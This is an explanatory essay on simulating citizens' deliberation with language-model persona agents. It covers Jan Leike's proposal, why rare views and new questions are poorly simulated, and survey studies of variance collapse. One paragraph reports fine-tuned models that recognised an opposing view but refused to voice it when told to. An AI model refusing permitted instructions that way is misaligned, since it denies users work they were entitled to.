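# Simulated human deliberation: its failures on unfamiliar questions and rare views, and the case against relying on it for high-stakes decisions

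## What simulated deliberation is, and the warning about rare views

Simulated deliberation is a discussion among several copies of a language model, in which each copy plays a person with a particular background. The outcome stands in for the decision real people would have reached. The method imitates the citizens' panel, an older democratic practice, at a small fraction of the cost.

In March 2023, Jan Leike proposed that AI companies use simulated deliberation to bring society's values into their systems. An 80,000 Hours interview that year introduced him as OpenAI's head of alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. His post, *A proposal for importing society's values*, appeared in his newsletter, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, and has a Korean translation, *사회적가치도입을위한제안* (2023). In it he warned that the simulation might keep failing on unfamiliar questions and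 very rare views, and that people should not rely on it too heavily for important decisions. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, a study from September 2026, argues against letting simulated participants replace the public in policy decisions.

### Mini-publics and deliberative polls

A mini-public is a small group of citizens, usually drawn by lot, who study a question, discuss it and give a judgement. Governments have asked such groups for advice on climate policy and electoral reform, which are too complex to reduce to a choice between two or three options. Members weigh reasons, which distinguishes the exercise from an ordinary argument. *Plurals* (2024), which describes software for running groups of language-model agents, adopts a definition of deliberation as an exchange in which people think over their preferences, values and interests on a question that affects them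 all.

A deliberative poll surveys the same people before and after they receive balanced information and discuss the question, so the organisers can measure how far opinion moved and in which direction. An ordinary poll captures only the opinions that people already hold. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* points out that ordinary polls also cover few judgements and that their results can swing with the wording of a question. Focus groups allow discussion but are too small to represent a wider population.

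These exercises can be large. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) lists an online deliberation on generative AI, held in October 2023, that brought together 1,602 people from four countries, in four languages and 166 discussion rooms, for a total of 3,243 participant-hours. At a Finnish event the following month, 266 people discussed drug policy and the taxation of fuel and motoring over five sessions, in Finnish or Swedish.

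Leike estimated that a reasonably representative mini-public would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and take weeks or months. He gave no breakdown of the cost, but the order of magnitude is enough for his argument. At 300,000 dollars a panel, a million questions would cost 300 billion dollars.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* notes that AI laboratories have funded research on democracy, which they define in terms of deliberation and sortition (selection by lot). It objects that deliberation is only one part of what keeps a democracy healthy. This objection applies to real panels, and it applies equally to simulated ones because a simulation can have at most the standing of the panel it copies.

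### How a language model speaks as a particular person

A language model is a program that continues text. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next word, picks one, and repeats the process, so the opening affects everything that follows. If the text opens with a description of a retired dairy farmer who votes conservative and distrusts large companies, and then asks a question about food safety, the model's continuation will lean towards what such a man might write. This is called conditioning, and a persona agent is one copy of a language model conditioned on a description of a person. A simulated panel of twelve persona agents is usually the same model, with the same parameters, run twelve times with different descriptions.

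Much depends on what goes into the description. Leike thought age, sex, income and party were a poor guide, since people who share a demographic profile often disagree. He preferred to have each participant write one or two pages about what had shaped their opinions, such as their upbringing, political leanings, firm moral convictions and formative experiences. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) instead compresses examples of a person's past ratings into a short description of that person's values in ordinary language. A second model then uses the description to estimate how the person would rate something else.

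A developer can also retrain the model on records of real people, so that it learns which ways of arguing go with which backgrounds. The standard of success for any method is fidelity, which is how closely a simulation matches what the real people it represents say, decide or come to think. A simulation can match on one of these and not on another. A persona agent may vote as its human counterpart would but give reasons the person would never give, or it may start with the person's opinion and keep it when the person would have changed their mind.

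### Leike's proposal, step by step

Leike wrote in a personal capacity and did not claim to be a social scientist. He distinguished individual preferences, which an AI system can adapt to and most users will want it to, from choices that apply to everyone, such as the system's default behavior and prohibited uses. Those choices require finding out what the group wants, but technology companies were making most of them alone. OpenAI's staff wrote the content policy for its models and often disagreed about the details. He feared that commercial incentives would settle such questions if nothing changed.

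His first step is to collect value questions. Paid reviewers read through conversations with chatbots and mark those in which the right answer depends on what a person cares about. These conversations involve statements on culturally or politically sensitive subjects, grey areas of the content policy, or default behaviour that some users might resent. The reviewers leave out mathematics and plain questions of fact. His examples include whether a chatbot should refuse to tell a racist joke and how it should answer a question about abortion.

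Next, people of varied backgrounds deliberate on these questions while the developers record everything. An AI assistant gathers the evidence, answers factual questions, and drafts a neutral briefing, like a Wikipedia article, that covers the main arguments and the scientific uncertainties. It may also act as an impartial facilitator. The participants concentrate on the value judgement. They read, question the assistant, argue with one another, perhaps find a compromise, and then explain how they decided.

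The third step is to train a model on the recordings through imitation learning, which adjusts the model until its output resembles recorded human behaviour. The model receives a participant's written background and the discussion up to a certain point, and training raises the probability it assigns to what the participant did next. Leike considered this the most technical part of the plan, but fairly simple if the developers had collected the data carefully.

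Then comes the simulation. Faced with a new value question, the developers start several copies of the model, give each a different background and let them deliberate with the same tools that the human participants had. A rule of aggregation converts the discussion into one answer. Leike discussed three such rules:

- The agents can talk until they reach a compromise. He suggested that developers might even make them keener to compromise than people are, but conceded that this would cost fidelity.
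- The agents can vote, with or without a ranking of the options. Ordinary voting, he noted, tends to work against a minority that holds its opinion strongly.
- The agents can use quadratic voting, a system in which each voter has a budget of credits and the price of votes rises with the square of their number, so that three votes on one issue cost nine credits. A minority can then spend heavily on what matters most to it. Among real people the system invites a black market in votes, which a simulation can simply rule out.

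The choice of rule directly affects rare opinions. A simulation may reproduce an unusual participant perfectly and still give that participant's view no weight in the answer. Leike therefore wanted developers to rerun each deliberation with a different mix of backgrounds and record how much the result changed.

### The contest button, and the reason for simulating at all

As an example use, Leike imagined a button beside every ChatGPT answer for contesting it. Pressing it would convene a simulated mini-public to consider whether the answer had been appropriate. The user could read the whole debate and its result on a separate page, and could join in. If the simulated panel disagreed with ChatGPT, the case could go to a human reviewer and then into the model's training, or the user could keep the matter private and have the result discarded. Leike saw this as a way for anyone to inspect and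 challenge a value judgement without letting those who take part most often or press their values hardest decide the outcome.

His reason for simulating panels instead of convening real ones was the number of judgements needed. Citizens can write an AI constitution, a list of principles that a developer uses to train a model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) later reported doing roughly that. Its researchers gathered principles from members of the public and fine-tuned a model to follow them. This model did better on a test of social bias than one trained on the developer's standard constitution, and equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. But applying the principles in training requires a judgement on each individual example, and there may be millions of them. No human panel could hear them all, and a system that has to respond to events needs at least a preliminary answer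 within minutes.

A language model removes the bottleneck. Leike estimated that in 2023 OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo was about 200 times cheaper than the fastest typist on the American minimum wage, so one dollar would buy a deliberation that would take people dozens of hours. He presented simulated deliberation as a cheap approximation to democratic decision-making and said explicitly that it should not replace the real thing. Scholars of deliberation have since made their own case for such simulations, mostly as an aid to research and to designing real panels.

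### Three measures of success

Leike listed three ways to find out whether the imitation works, and he did not value them equally.

The easiest measure to compute is validation loss, a standard machine learning metric. Developers hold back some of the recordings during training, then compute how low a probability the model assigned to the words people actually used. Leike thought this was of little use here because it rewards the model for predicting exact phrasing, while he cared about the spirit of the values and of the discussion. If a participant said "I could never accept that" and the simulation produced "that is out of the question for me", the two express the same position, but the loss counts the difference in wording as an error.

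A second option is to ask the people who took part in the recorded deliberations. Each would score how well the model represents their values and how they deliberate, and would compare one version of the model with another. Their answers would measure how well represented they feel.

Leike came closest to endorsing the third measure, agreement with real mini-publics. Developers put the same question to a simulated panel and a real one, then compare the decisions. This is the most expensive test because every comparison requires a real mini-public, which the simulation is meant to avoid. He still rated it highest because it is closest to the system's purpose, which is to decide as real people would.

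That reasoning is sound, but agreement on the decision is a coarse test. Suppose that a real panel approves a proposal by 70 votes to 30 and its simulated counterpart approves it by 95 to 5. The simulation passes the test, although a quarter of the votes have changed. A single badly simulated panellist with an unusual opinion will alter the verdict even less often. The measure that Leike trusted most would therefore almost never detect one of the errors he warned about, unless the developers also compare the spread of votes and the reasons given. Participants' scores could reveal the error, but only if somebody with the unusual opinion happened to be on the panel.

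### What the warning claims

The warning takes up only two sentences near the end of a long list of advantages and drawbacks, and its parts carry different weight.

Leike starts with the risk that the simulation will not model human deliberation faithfully. He expects this risk to fall as models grow and data accumulate, but he gives no measurements to support this, and most of the studies of scale that could test it came later. Two other drawbacks on his list are presumably part of the same risk. Language models pick up harmful stereotypes from their training text, and the models of 2023 were poor at changing their minds during a discussion the way people do. Both are failures on ordinary people and ordinary questions, where better models and more recordings might plausibly help.

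Leike then makes an exception for out-of-distribution cases and very niche views, where performance might always remain worse. He raises this as a possibility and does not claim to have proved it. If he is right, a good average score is weak evidence of performance on these cases, because the average can improve for years while performance on them does not.

Leike concludes from this that people facing a really important decision should take care not to rely too much on a simulated democratic process. This warning is about degree, but earlier in the post he set a stricter rule that important decisions must always involve people, through real mini-publics or other democratic institutions. That rule could hold even if the simulation made no errors. Leike conceded several points that support it: nobody actually takes part in his scheme, most people would not understand the technology, and no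 one can be held responsible when a decision turns out badly.

He drew no line between important decisions and small ones. A single dispute over a chatbot's joke is surely small, but thousands of such rulings, used to train a system with a vast number of users, form a policy on what that system will tell people. That policy may well be important.

### New questions, under-represented populations and niche views

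A case is out-of-distribution when the question, the people or the circumstances are unlike those on which developers trained or checked the model. A niche view is one held by so few people that training data and ordinary samples contain few or no examples of it. Both are easy to confuse with a third difficulty, which is simulating groups about whom the training text contains too little information.

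A question can be new to the model even when the panel and its opinions are ordinary. Leike mentioned which medicines are safe enough to approve as one of the harder decisions in which AI might one day have a part. A model trained on recorded debates about jokes and abortion would have no examples of how people weigh a drug's side effects against a few more months of life for the dying. Circumstances can also change. After an epidemic, the same citizens may answer an old question differently, and a model trained on earlier recordings would miss the shift until its developers repeated the first three steps, as Leike proposed they should.

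An under-represented population is a group that appears less in training text than its size would warrant. People who do not post online are an example, and Leike acknowledged that many people are uncomfortable sharing their opinions there or do not want to. There may be millions of them, with opinions much like everybody else's. Large groups can also be simulated poorly. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) examined how language models predict voters' choices when the models give weight to the voters' long-term interests. On issues without clear expert agreement, the predictions often drifted towards the model's own default positions, especially for Republican and lower-income voter profiles. The drift was also more evident in larger models, which weakens the hope that scale will help. The finding shows that a simulation can go wrong even on groups of tens of millions whose opinions are not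 niche, though it does not establish that a shortage of text caused the bias.

Drug makers have long used an extract from horseshoe crab blood to check injectable medicines for bacterial toxins. A hypothetical panellist with a niche view might refuse to approve any medicine tested this way, however many lives it saved. If she were a middle-aged accountant who posts online every day, the model would have no trouble with her background or with the question of drug approval, but it would have no example of someone who thinks as she does. If one person in a thousand shared her opinion, a random panel of 100 would include no such person about nine times in ten, and even a panel of 1,602, the size of the 2023 event on generative AI, would include none about one time in five.

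The loss would hardly matter in a survey, since one person in a thousand shifts the result by a tenth of a percentage point. In deliberation people listen to one another, so a simulation without the accountant loses her arguments as well as her vote. Even if she persuaded nobody to share her conclusion, she might mention a fact that changes how the others see the question, for instance that a synthetic substitute for the crab extract exists.

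The remedies also differ. Developers can record new deliberations when a new question arises and recruit people from a group that is underrepresented in the training text. Neither measure will reliably uncover an opinion that nobody knew to look for.

Leike counted it as a merit of simulated deliberation that it could represent even subgroups with no living members, such as Asian transgender men who were born in Sweden in the 1950s and like the novels of Greg Egan, a science-fiction writer. People with this rare combination of traits need not hold rare opinions. Leike also insisted that developers keep testing some of the simulated results on real people, but he recognised that this works only when a real person with the simulated background can deliberate. No such person exists for this subgroup, so there is no way to find out whether the simulation of its views is accurate.

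## Theory: why errors should gather on rare views and unfamiliar questions

Leike did not explain why unfamiliar questions and niche views should be harder to simulate. Machine learning research offers several reasons, most of them developed for other problems, such as recognising rare birds in photographs. More data or a different training method would weaken some of these reasons but not others.

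### Training minimises the average error

A developer trains a model by adjusting its parameters until its average error over the training examples is low. *Just Train Twice* (2021), a paper about groups on which models do badly, gives the standard objective as

J(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ),

where θ stands for the parameters, n for the number of examples and ℓ for the error on one of them. All examples weigh the same, so a group of people counts for exactly its share of the data.

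Suppose that 98 per cent of the people a model simulates hold common views and 2 per cent hold rare ones. The model gets 5 per cent of the majority's answers wrong and 60 per cent of the minority's. Its overall error is 0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × 60 = 6.1 per cent. Removing every error on the minority would lower overall error by 1.2 percentage points, while cutting the majority's error from 5 to 3 per cent would lower it by almost 2. A developer trying to reduce overall error would therefore choose to work on the majority, and the model would still get most of the minority's answers wrong.

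The example assumes that the developer has to choose between the majority and the minority. But a model can reduce its errors on both, and the average error is lowest when it makes no errors on anyone. With enough capacity and enough examples, training should start to reduce errors on the minority once there is little left to gain on the majority. The argument therefore predicts only that rare groups improve late. In practice, *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (2026) notes that models trained to minimize average error often underperform on minority or under-represented groups.

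Developers can instead train a model to minimise the error rate of the group that fares worst. In the example, that rate starts at 60 per cent. Reducing the majority's errors doesn't change it, but correcting the minority's errors lowers it to 5 per cent. This method is called group distributionally robust optimisation, and its theory is well developed but relies on demanding assumptions. *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) assumes that the groups are known in advance and that the loss is convex, which roughly means that the error surface is shaped like a single bowl. A large language model's loss is not convex, and nobody can list every niche view.

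*Just Train Twice* discusses a variant that needs no list of groups. It minimises the average loss over the fraction α of training examples with the highest loss, and this puts an upper bound on the worst group's loss when α is close to the smallest group's share of the data. In opinion data, however, the highest-loss examples will include slips, jokes and careless clicks along with rare convictions. The method also can't help with a view that is absent from the data, because there is no loss to minimise.

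The worst group's loss can be high even when the model represents that group correctly. If a group splits evenly on a question, even a perfect simulation cannot predict which side its next member will take, so the loss stays high and training keeps returning to that group. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) argues for measuring how far the model is from the true expected answer in each group, and notes that this requires new techniques.

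### Views that the recordings miss

A model cannot imitate a participant whom the developers never recorded. If a share p of the population holds a view and the developers draw n participants at random, the chance that none of them holds it is (1 − p)ⁿ. If one person in 200 holds the view and the developers record 300 participants, that chance is 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22 per cent. The chance that exactly one participant holds it is another 34 per cent, so more often than not the developers have one example or none. They would need about 600 participants to be 95 per cent sure of including at least one person who holds the view, and about 3,000 if only one person in a thousand held it.

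The formula assumes that everyone is equally likely to take part. People who distrust technology companies may well decline the invitation, which would make the effective p for their opinions lower than the true p.

A population contains many rare views, so omissions add up even if each seems tolerable alone. If 40 unrelated opinions were each held by one person in 200, about nine of them would be missing from the 300 recordings. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) analysed data like this, in which most categories are rare but together make up a good part of the whole. He modelled a dataset as a mixture of subpopulations, such as photographs of different bird species in different settings. The learner does not know in advance how common each subpopulation is, and often cannot label its members correctly before seeing an example.

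In a sample of n examples, some subpopulations appear only once. Such a subpopulation may be so rare that it will never matter, or it may make up around 1/n of all cases, which is enough to matter. A learner cannot tell which from a single example. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2020) finds the same difficulty in a related model. Feldman proved that a learner's expected error exceeds the best achievable error by at least τ₁ times the number of these single examples it gets wrong, where τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. In his example with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 samples, the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17 per cent of the samples are then the only ones from their subpopulation, and a learner that fits them badly does about 7 percentage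 points worse than the best possible.

How far this theory applies to opinions depends on two conditions. The first is that rare cases together make up a substantial share of the data, which may well be true of opinions. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) gives 5 to 10 per cent of the dataset as an example. The second is that few labels are wrong, which is more doubtful for opinions. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites a 37 per cent rate of disagreement between raters in one collection of preferences about chatbot answers, much of it probably random. If a lone panellist refuses any medicine tested on horseshoe crab extract, it may not be possible to tell from the recording whether they acted from conviction or misread the question.

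Feldman also uses his theorem to explain why strong privacy guarantees, which stop a model from memorising any one person's data, reduce accuracy more for less common groups. A developer would have good reason to protect the personal histories of Leike's participants, but that protection would do the most damage to the simulation of people whose views appear only once.

More recordings help with any particular view. Among 30,000 participants, an opinion held by one person in 200 would appear about 150 times. But a view held by roughly one person in 30,000 would appear only about once. Collecting more data captures rarer views, but some will still be too rare to be covered well. This is perhaps the most defensible reading of Leike's suggestion that performance on niche views might always lag.

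### One description fits people who disagree

A persona agent works from a description of a person, which narrows down that person's opinions but doesn't determine them. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) examined ten datasets in which people had rated texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness and irony. It used regression to estimate how much of the variation in ratings came from the raters' recorded backgrounds, after allowing for differences between the texts. The share ranged from 0.5 to 10.6 per cent. In a 2012 American election survey, by contrast, background, attitudes and behaviour together explained 72 per cent of the variation in presidential votes.

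Deciding whether a chatbot should refuse a racist joke is closer to rating a tweet than to choosing a president. Hu and Collier call their regression a weak baseline because it doesn't account for how traits combine, and most of the datasets recorded only basic demographics. The pages of personal history that Leike wanted would presumably explain more of the variation, but a simulation would still need another source for the rest.

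How a model should handle that remainder depends on how its developers score it. Suppose that 80 per cent of the people who fit a description favour a policy and 20 per cent oppose it. A model that always answers "favour" will match a randomly chosen member of the group 80 per cent of the time. A model that reproduces the real split, answering "oppose" one time in five, will match only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of the time. Li, Li and Qiu (2025) prove the general case in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*. If pᵢ is the share of people who hold opinion i and qᵢ is the probability that the model gives it, the expected rate of matches is Σ pᵢqᵢ. This rate can never exceed the share of the most common opinion, and the model reaches that maximum by always giving that opinion.

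They also compared two ways of simulating answers about abortion, using data from a 2020 American election survey. Always giving the most common answer in each demographic group would match 56 per cent of respondents, while a perfect copy of the real distribution would match 44 per cent. Ranking simulations by individual matches will therefore favour the one that omits every minority view within each group.

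Li and colleagues attribute this effect to how language models learn to predict the next word, but this goes too far. Next-word training scores a model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. If a group splits 80/20, a model gets the best average score by predicting 80/20. Putting 99 per cent on the majority answer would nearly double its average loss, because of the large penalty whenever the minority answer came up. Leike's imitation learning uses the same kind of score, so in principle it preserves dissent. Minority answers are lost when the model is scored by how often its answer matches a person's, when only its likeliest answer is used, or when it is trained further to give a single good response. Numerical ratings have a similar problem when the model is scored by squared error, because the best guess is then the group's mean. If half a group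 rates a joke 1 out of 7 for offensiveness and half rates it 7, the best guess is 4, which nobody chose.

The models that Li and colleagues tested had all been further trained as chatbots, and their simulated groups were much more uniform than the real ones. Describing the personas in more detail does not reliably fix this. With less detailed descriptions, GPT-4's dominant answer on abortion was free choice. When the researchers described the same population by sex, race, education and religion, the dominant answer became permission only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life.

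### Post-training and the single acceptable answer

A base model is a language model trained only to continue text. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and answer in a preferred manner. Often, they ask raters which of two answers they prefer, fit a reward model to those choices, and train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, limits how much the language model changes from its starting point. A number β sets the strength of the penalty.

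Slocum and colleagues calculated the result of this procedure when training reaches its optimum. If a share p of raters prefers one of two answers, the model's final odds of giving that answer are its starting odds multiplied by (p/(1 − p)) to the power 1/β. Typical values of β lie between 0.01 and 0.1. If β is 0.1, raters split 80 to 20 and the model began with no preference, the odds are four to the tenth power, or about a million to one, so the model gives the majority's answer 99.9999 per cent of the time. If only one rater in 200 prefers an answer, the same β and starting point give odds of about 10²³ to one against it.

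Real training stops short of the optimum, and the formula describes answers to a plain question. A persona agent is instructed to speak as someone else, so a narrow default need not matter if the instructions can override it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether instructions can do this in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one for each end of a cultural value, such as individualism versus collectivism. Across six such values, they trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 towards one end or the other. They left some questions out of the training, including all those about work and family, and checked at intervals whether the models could still answer for the opposite side when told to.

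At first, all three models could easily be steered to either side. Under supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, they soon chose the trained side on nearly every held-back question. With more training, they also stopped following instructions to take the other side, and this problem spread to topics the training had not covered. In most failures, the model could no longer identify which answer belonged to the opposing view. Much less often, it identified the answer correctly but refused to give it. The ability to take the other side lasted longer in free-form answers than in multiple-choice ones, but it eventually declined there too.

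The experiment was deliberately one-sided, and Dierking and colleagues do not present it as representative of commercial models, whose post-training mixes many aims. They also found that the damage was reversible. Brief training in recognising which answer expresses which value restored both recognition and steering to over 90 per cent in Llama checkpoints that had almost entirely lost the opposing view. The training questions resembled the steering questions, so some of the recovery may be transfer between similar tasks.

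Other work also suggests that collapse is not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some models are more varied than the people or texts they should match, and that further fine-tuning can bring variety closer to the right level whether it starts too high or too low. This is encouraging for Leike's plan, since training on recorded deliberations is fine-tuning by imitation. Training on preferences looks less promising. The same paper cites evidence that raters favour answers to which the base model already gave high probability, even among equally correct ones, so a reward model that predicted raters' preferences perfectly would still favour conventional answers. Research cited in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) finds that adding randomness when the model answers does not restore the variety that training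 removed.

Developers can also change the objective. Slocum and colleagues divide the penalty into two parts so that a developer can set the variety of answers separately. At one setting, the model reproduces the raters' split in proportion, but they got the best results somewhere between that setting and the standard one. Dierking and colleagues let the developer specify the mix of views the model should express, and show that any view with a positive weight in that mix keeps some probability however strongly the model is optimized for reward. A view with zero weight ends with zero probability, so the method protects only the minority views that the developer thought to include.

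### A test on simulated survey users

*An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) looked for these failures in simulations of individual people. The study took 100 random respondents and 16 questions on gender, politics and religion from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 and Qwen 3 each received a respondent's profile, which could include more than 20 items such as birth decade, schooling, income and denomination, and had to predict that person's answers.

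The researchers compared three ways of asking. In direct prompting, the model just answered. In chain-of-thought prompting, it reasoned step by step first. The third method was their own, ClaimSim. For each trait in the profile, the model wrote five claims that a person with that trait might make about the question, then summarised them, noting where they conflicted. It then answered the question, given all the summaries.

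The results below are for direct prompting. The main figure is the share of answers that exactly matched the respondent's, and the figure in brackets is the share that matched after the researchers merged the options into agreement and disagreement.

| Model | Gender | Politics | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% (66%) | 41% (73%) | 28% (52%) |
| Qwen 3 | 40% (66%) | 37% (69%) | 33% (59%) |
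| Llama 4 | 33% (65%) | 35% (69%) | 33% (58%) |

On a question with four options, blind guessing is right 25 per cent of the time. Drawing 200 more respondents made no significant difference. Step-by-step reasoning did not consistently help, although Llama 4's score on gender rose from 33 to 42 per cent.

ClaimSim spread the answers more widely but did not reliably bring them closer to real ones. Yu and colleagues measured the distance between simulated and real answers by how far probability would have to move along the answer scale to turn one distribution into the other. ClaimSim came closest in five of the nine combinations of model and subject. With GPT-4o-mini, it cut the distance on religion from 0.70 to 0.47 but raised it on politics from 0.63 to 0.96. With the same model, the share of exact matches on gender fell from 40 to 30 per cent.

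The researchers found two main failures when they read the output. First, the models handled conflicting evidence about a person badly. One respondent, a man born in the 1970s with a mid-level education, agreed that university matters more for a boy than for a girl. ClaimSim produced a claim from his sex that boys benefit more, and a claim from his education that both benefit equally. The model followed the second claim and wrongly predicted that he would disagree. Second, on half of the questions, the claims agreed with the question whatever the person's profile. For example, when asked whether a government should have the right to keep people under video surveillance in public places, the models wrote claims in favour for every demographic group. ClaimSim produced diverse claims on every religious question and 60 per cent of the gender questions, but on only 15 per cent of the political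 ones.

In an appendix to the paper, Yu and colleagues compare demographic groups in pairs. The groups' distributions of attitudes differed in about 66 per cent of cases, though the threshold for a difference was low. So the models did respond to profiles, but not always by enough to change an answer. Yu and colleagues attribute the models' fixed viewpoints to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of post-training described above, but this is an inference because they tested no base models. They also left out reasoning models, and all three models they tested are now well behind the best available.

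Low accuracy on individuals is also hard to interpret, because even an ideal simulator will often miss if a profile does not determine an opinion. Yu and colleagues did not estimate the best accuracy possible with the same information. Hu and Collier made such an estimate for a set of survey questions, and their best large model captured 81 per cent of the variation that a regression trained on the real answers could explain. Some of the misses in the table surely involve people whose opinions nobody could have predicted from a list of traits. The distances between distributions are harder to explain this way, because a faithful simulation would get the overall spread of opinion right even if it could not tell which person held which opinion.

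### Questions without a human answer

All these tests used questions that people had already answered. On a new question, the model must extrapolate from how people with certain backgrounds have argued about other things. Sometimes this is easy. A person who objects to every new tax will probably object to the next one. In other cases the public has no settled opinion yet, and what people come to think may depend on things the recordings don't contain, such as which politicians take up the issue, what goes wrong first, or an argument that nobody has made yet.

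A model's success on familiar questions is a poor guide to its success on unfamiliar ones. *MillStone* (2025), a study of how documents sway language models, cites research in which a model's agreement with a culture on some issues did not predict its agreement on others, and small changes in a question's format altered the answers. In experiments by Dierking and colleagues, however, preferences trained into the models did carry over to new topics. A model's own leanings may therefore carry over to unfamiliar questions more reliably than its knowledge of the people it represents.

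These errors are also hard to notice. Comparison with survey data exposes a simulation's mistakes on an old question, but a new question has no such data until somebody convenes real people. Rerunning the simulation does not help much, because the persona agents share one set of parameters and are likely to make the same mistaken extrapolation. Twelve citizens who misjudge a new issue may err in different directions, and discussion gives them a chance to discover their mistakes.

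Developers can partly check how a model handles unfamiliar questions by testing it on past events. Li and colleagues describe a study in which a model answered hypothetical questions about a pandemic as liberals and conservatives might have in 2019. Researchers can compare such answers with what people later thought, if the model's training text stops before the event. This tests how well the model extrapolates to past surprises, but the next one may be of a different kind.

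### Rare among people, common in text

A view that few people hold often has many written examples, though the argument so far has assumed otherwise. Very few people believe that the Earth is flat, but believers and critics have written about it at length, and language models' training text includes much of that writing. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) found that a model's accuracy on a factual question depended on how many documents about it were in the training text. If the same holds for opinions, a model's accuracy on a view depends on how often the view appears in that text, and the number of people who hold it matters only to the extent that the two are correlated.

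A view can be rare among people but common in training text, or the reverse. Li and colleagues point out that people do not have equal opportunities to publish their opinions and that some opinions spread more easily than others. A small movement of prolific writers may be easier to simulate than a large population that seldom writes anything, and researchers have since measured a link between how often a region appears in training text and how simulations of its people change with scale. The missing-view formula is therefore too pessimistic on its own. It gives the chance that 300 recordings contain no holder of a view, but the view may have appeared thousands of times in the model's training text before the model was given any recordings.

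A model may also be able to infer a view that is missing from its training data. If the description of the accountant who rejects crab-tested medicines includes the principle that people may not harm animals for human benefit, a reader can guess her vote without a transcript. Many unusual opinions come from applying ordinary principles unusually strictly. Dierking and colleagues could easily steer their models before the one-sided training, which supports this, although the values they used are among the best documented in psychology.

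This serious objection removes a large class of rare views from Leike's exception, but it is weaker for deliberation than for voting. A persona agent that deduces its opinions from a principle will be perfectly consistent, but the real accountant may accept a crab-tested vaccine for her daughter and feel uneasy about it. Text about a small movement may come mostly from its opponents, so the agent could repeat their version of her view. Neither the principle nor the text shows how she would respond if a neighbour told her about the synthetic substitute.

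Retrieval, in which the model looks up relevant documents before answering, can make up for thin training text. The 2022 study found that retrieval reduced the dependence on training text, and estimated that models would have to be many orders of magnitude larger to achieve the same through size alone. But someone has to know what to search for. Neither method reaches views that are rare both in text and among people and that follow from no familiar principle. Ordinary testing is unlikely to show how many such views there are, since *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) concludes that existing evaluation practices obscure how models behave on rare cases.

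## Survey comparisons: how simulated opinions differ from real ones

Simulations are easiest to check against surveys, because many real answers already exist. Most studies, like the one by Yu and colleagues, give a language model a real respondent's profile and a question from the survey, and have it pick an answer. Researchers repeat this hundreds or thousands of times, then compare the simulated answers with the real ones. They call the simulated respondents a silicon sample.

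*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) describes three usual comparisons. Researchers count how often a simulated answer matches the individual's own, measure how close the simulated share choosing each option is to the real share, or check whether answers to different questions correlate as they do among real people. Counting individual matches is the least useful for rare opinions because, as Li and colleagues showed, a model can score higher by dropping minority answers. GPT-4 matched 49 per cent of respondents on their abortion question, more than a perfect copy of the real distribution would have.

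### Early hope and doubt

In *Out of One, Many* (2023), Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 detailed backstories based on the traits of real Americans. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) reports that in some settings the simulated answers came close to those of the matching subgroups. This raised hopes that a model could stand in for people who are expensive or hard to recruit.

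Santurkar and colleagues (2023) compared models' answers with the public's on 1,498 survey questions from Pew, an American polling organisation. According to *Speak vs. Know* (2026), they found that the models over-represented some demographic groups and under-represented others. Bisbee and colleagues (2024) found that simulated answers could approximate a survey's averages but varied less than real ones. In the simulated answers, links between people's traits and their opinions often differed from those in the survey and, as *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) notes, sometimes ran in the opposite direction.

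*Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites research in which simulations predicted the effects of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters did. But an effect of this kind is usually a difference between two averages, and a simulation can get an average right without including anyone who holds a minority opinion.

### The right average without the minority

In this invented example, 100 people rate how strongly they agree that a regulator should approve a new medicine, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

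| Answer | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| 1, strongly disagree | 3 | 0 |
| 2, disagree | 7 | 0 |
| 3, neither | 20 | 33 |
| 4, agree | 60 | 67 |
| 5, strongly agree | 10 | 0 |
| Average | 3.67 | 3.67 |

The averages are identical, but the simulation is missing all ten opponents and all ten enthusiasts. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, falls from 0.86 to 0.47. Researchers use the term variance collapse when simulated answers cluster far more tightly than those of the people simulated. If these 100 agents deliberated, nobody would argue against approval.

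*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found something similar when it compared ten models with real data from an unpublished 2010 Korean experiment, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. The 52 participants, all in their twenties, said whether they would buy instant noodles under 12 different promotions, which brand they would choose and how many packs they would take. Four of the models chose to buy every time. Their average error on the purchase rate was only 4.8 percentage points, because participants declined to buy in just 4.8% of their answers, but these models reproduced none of those refusals.

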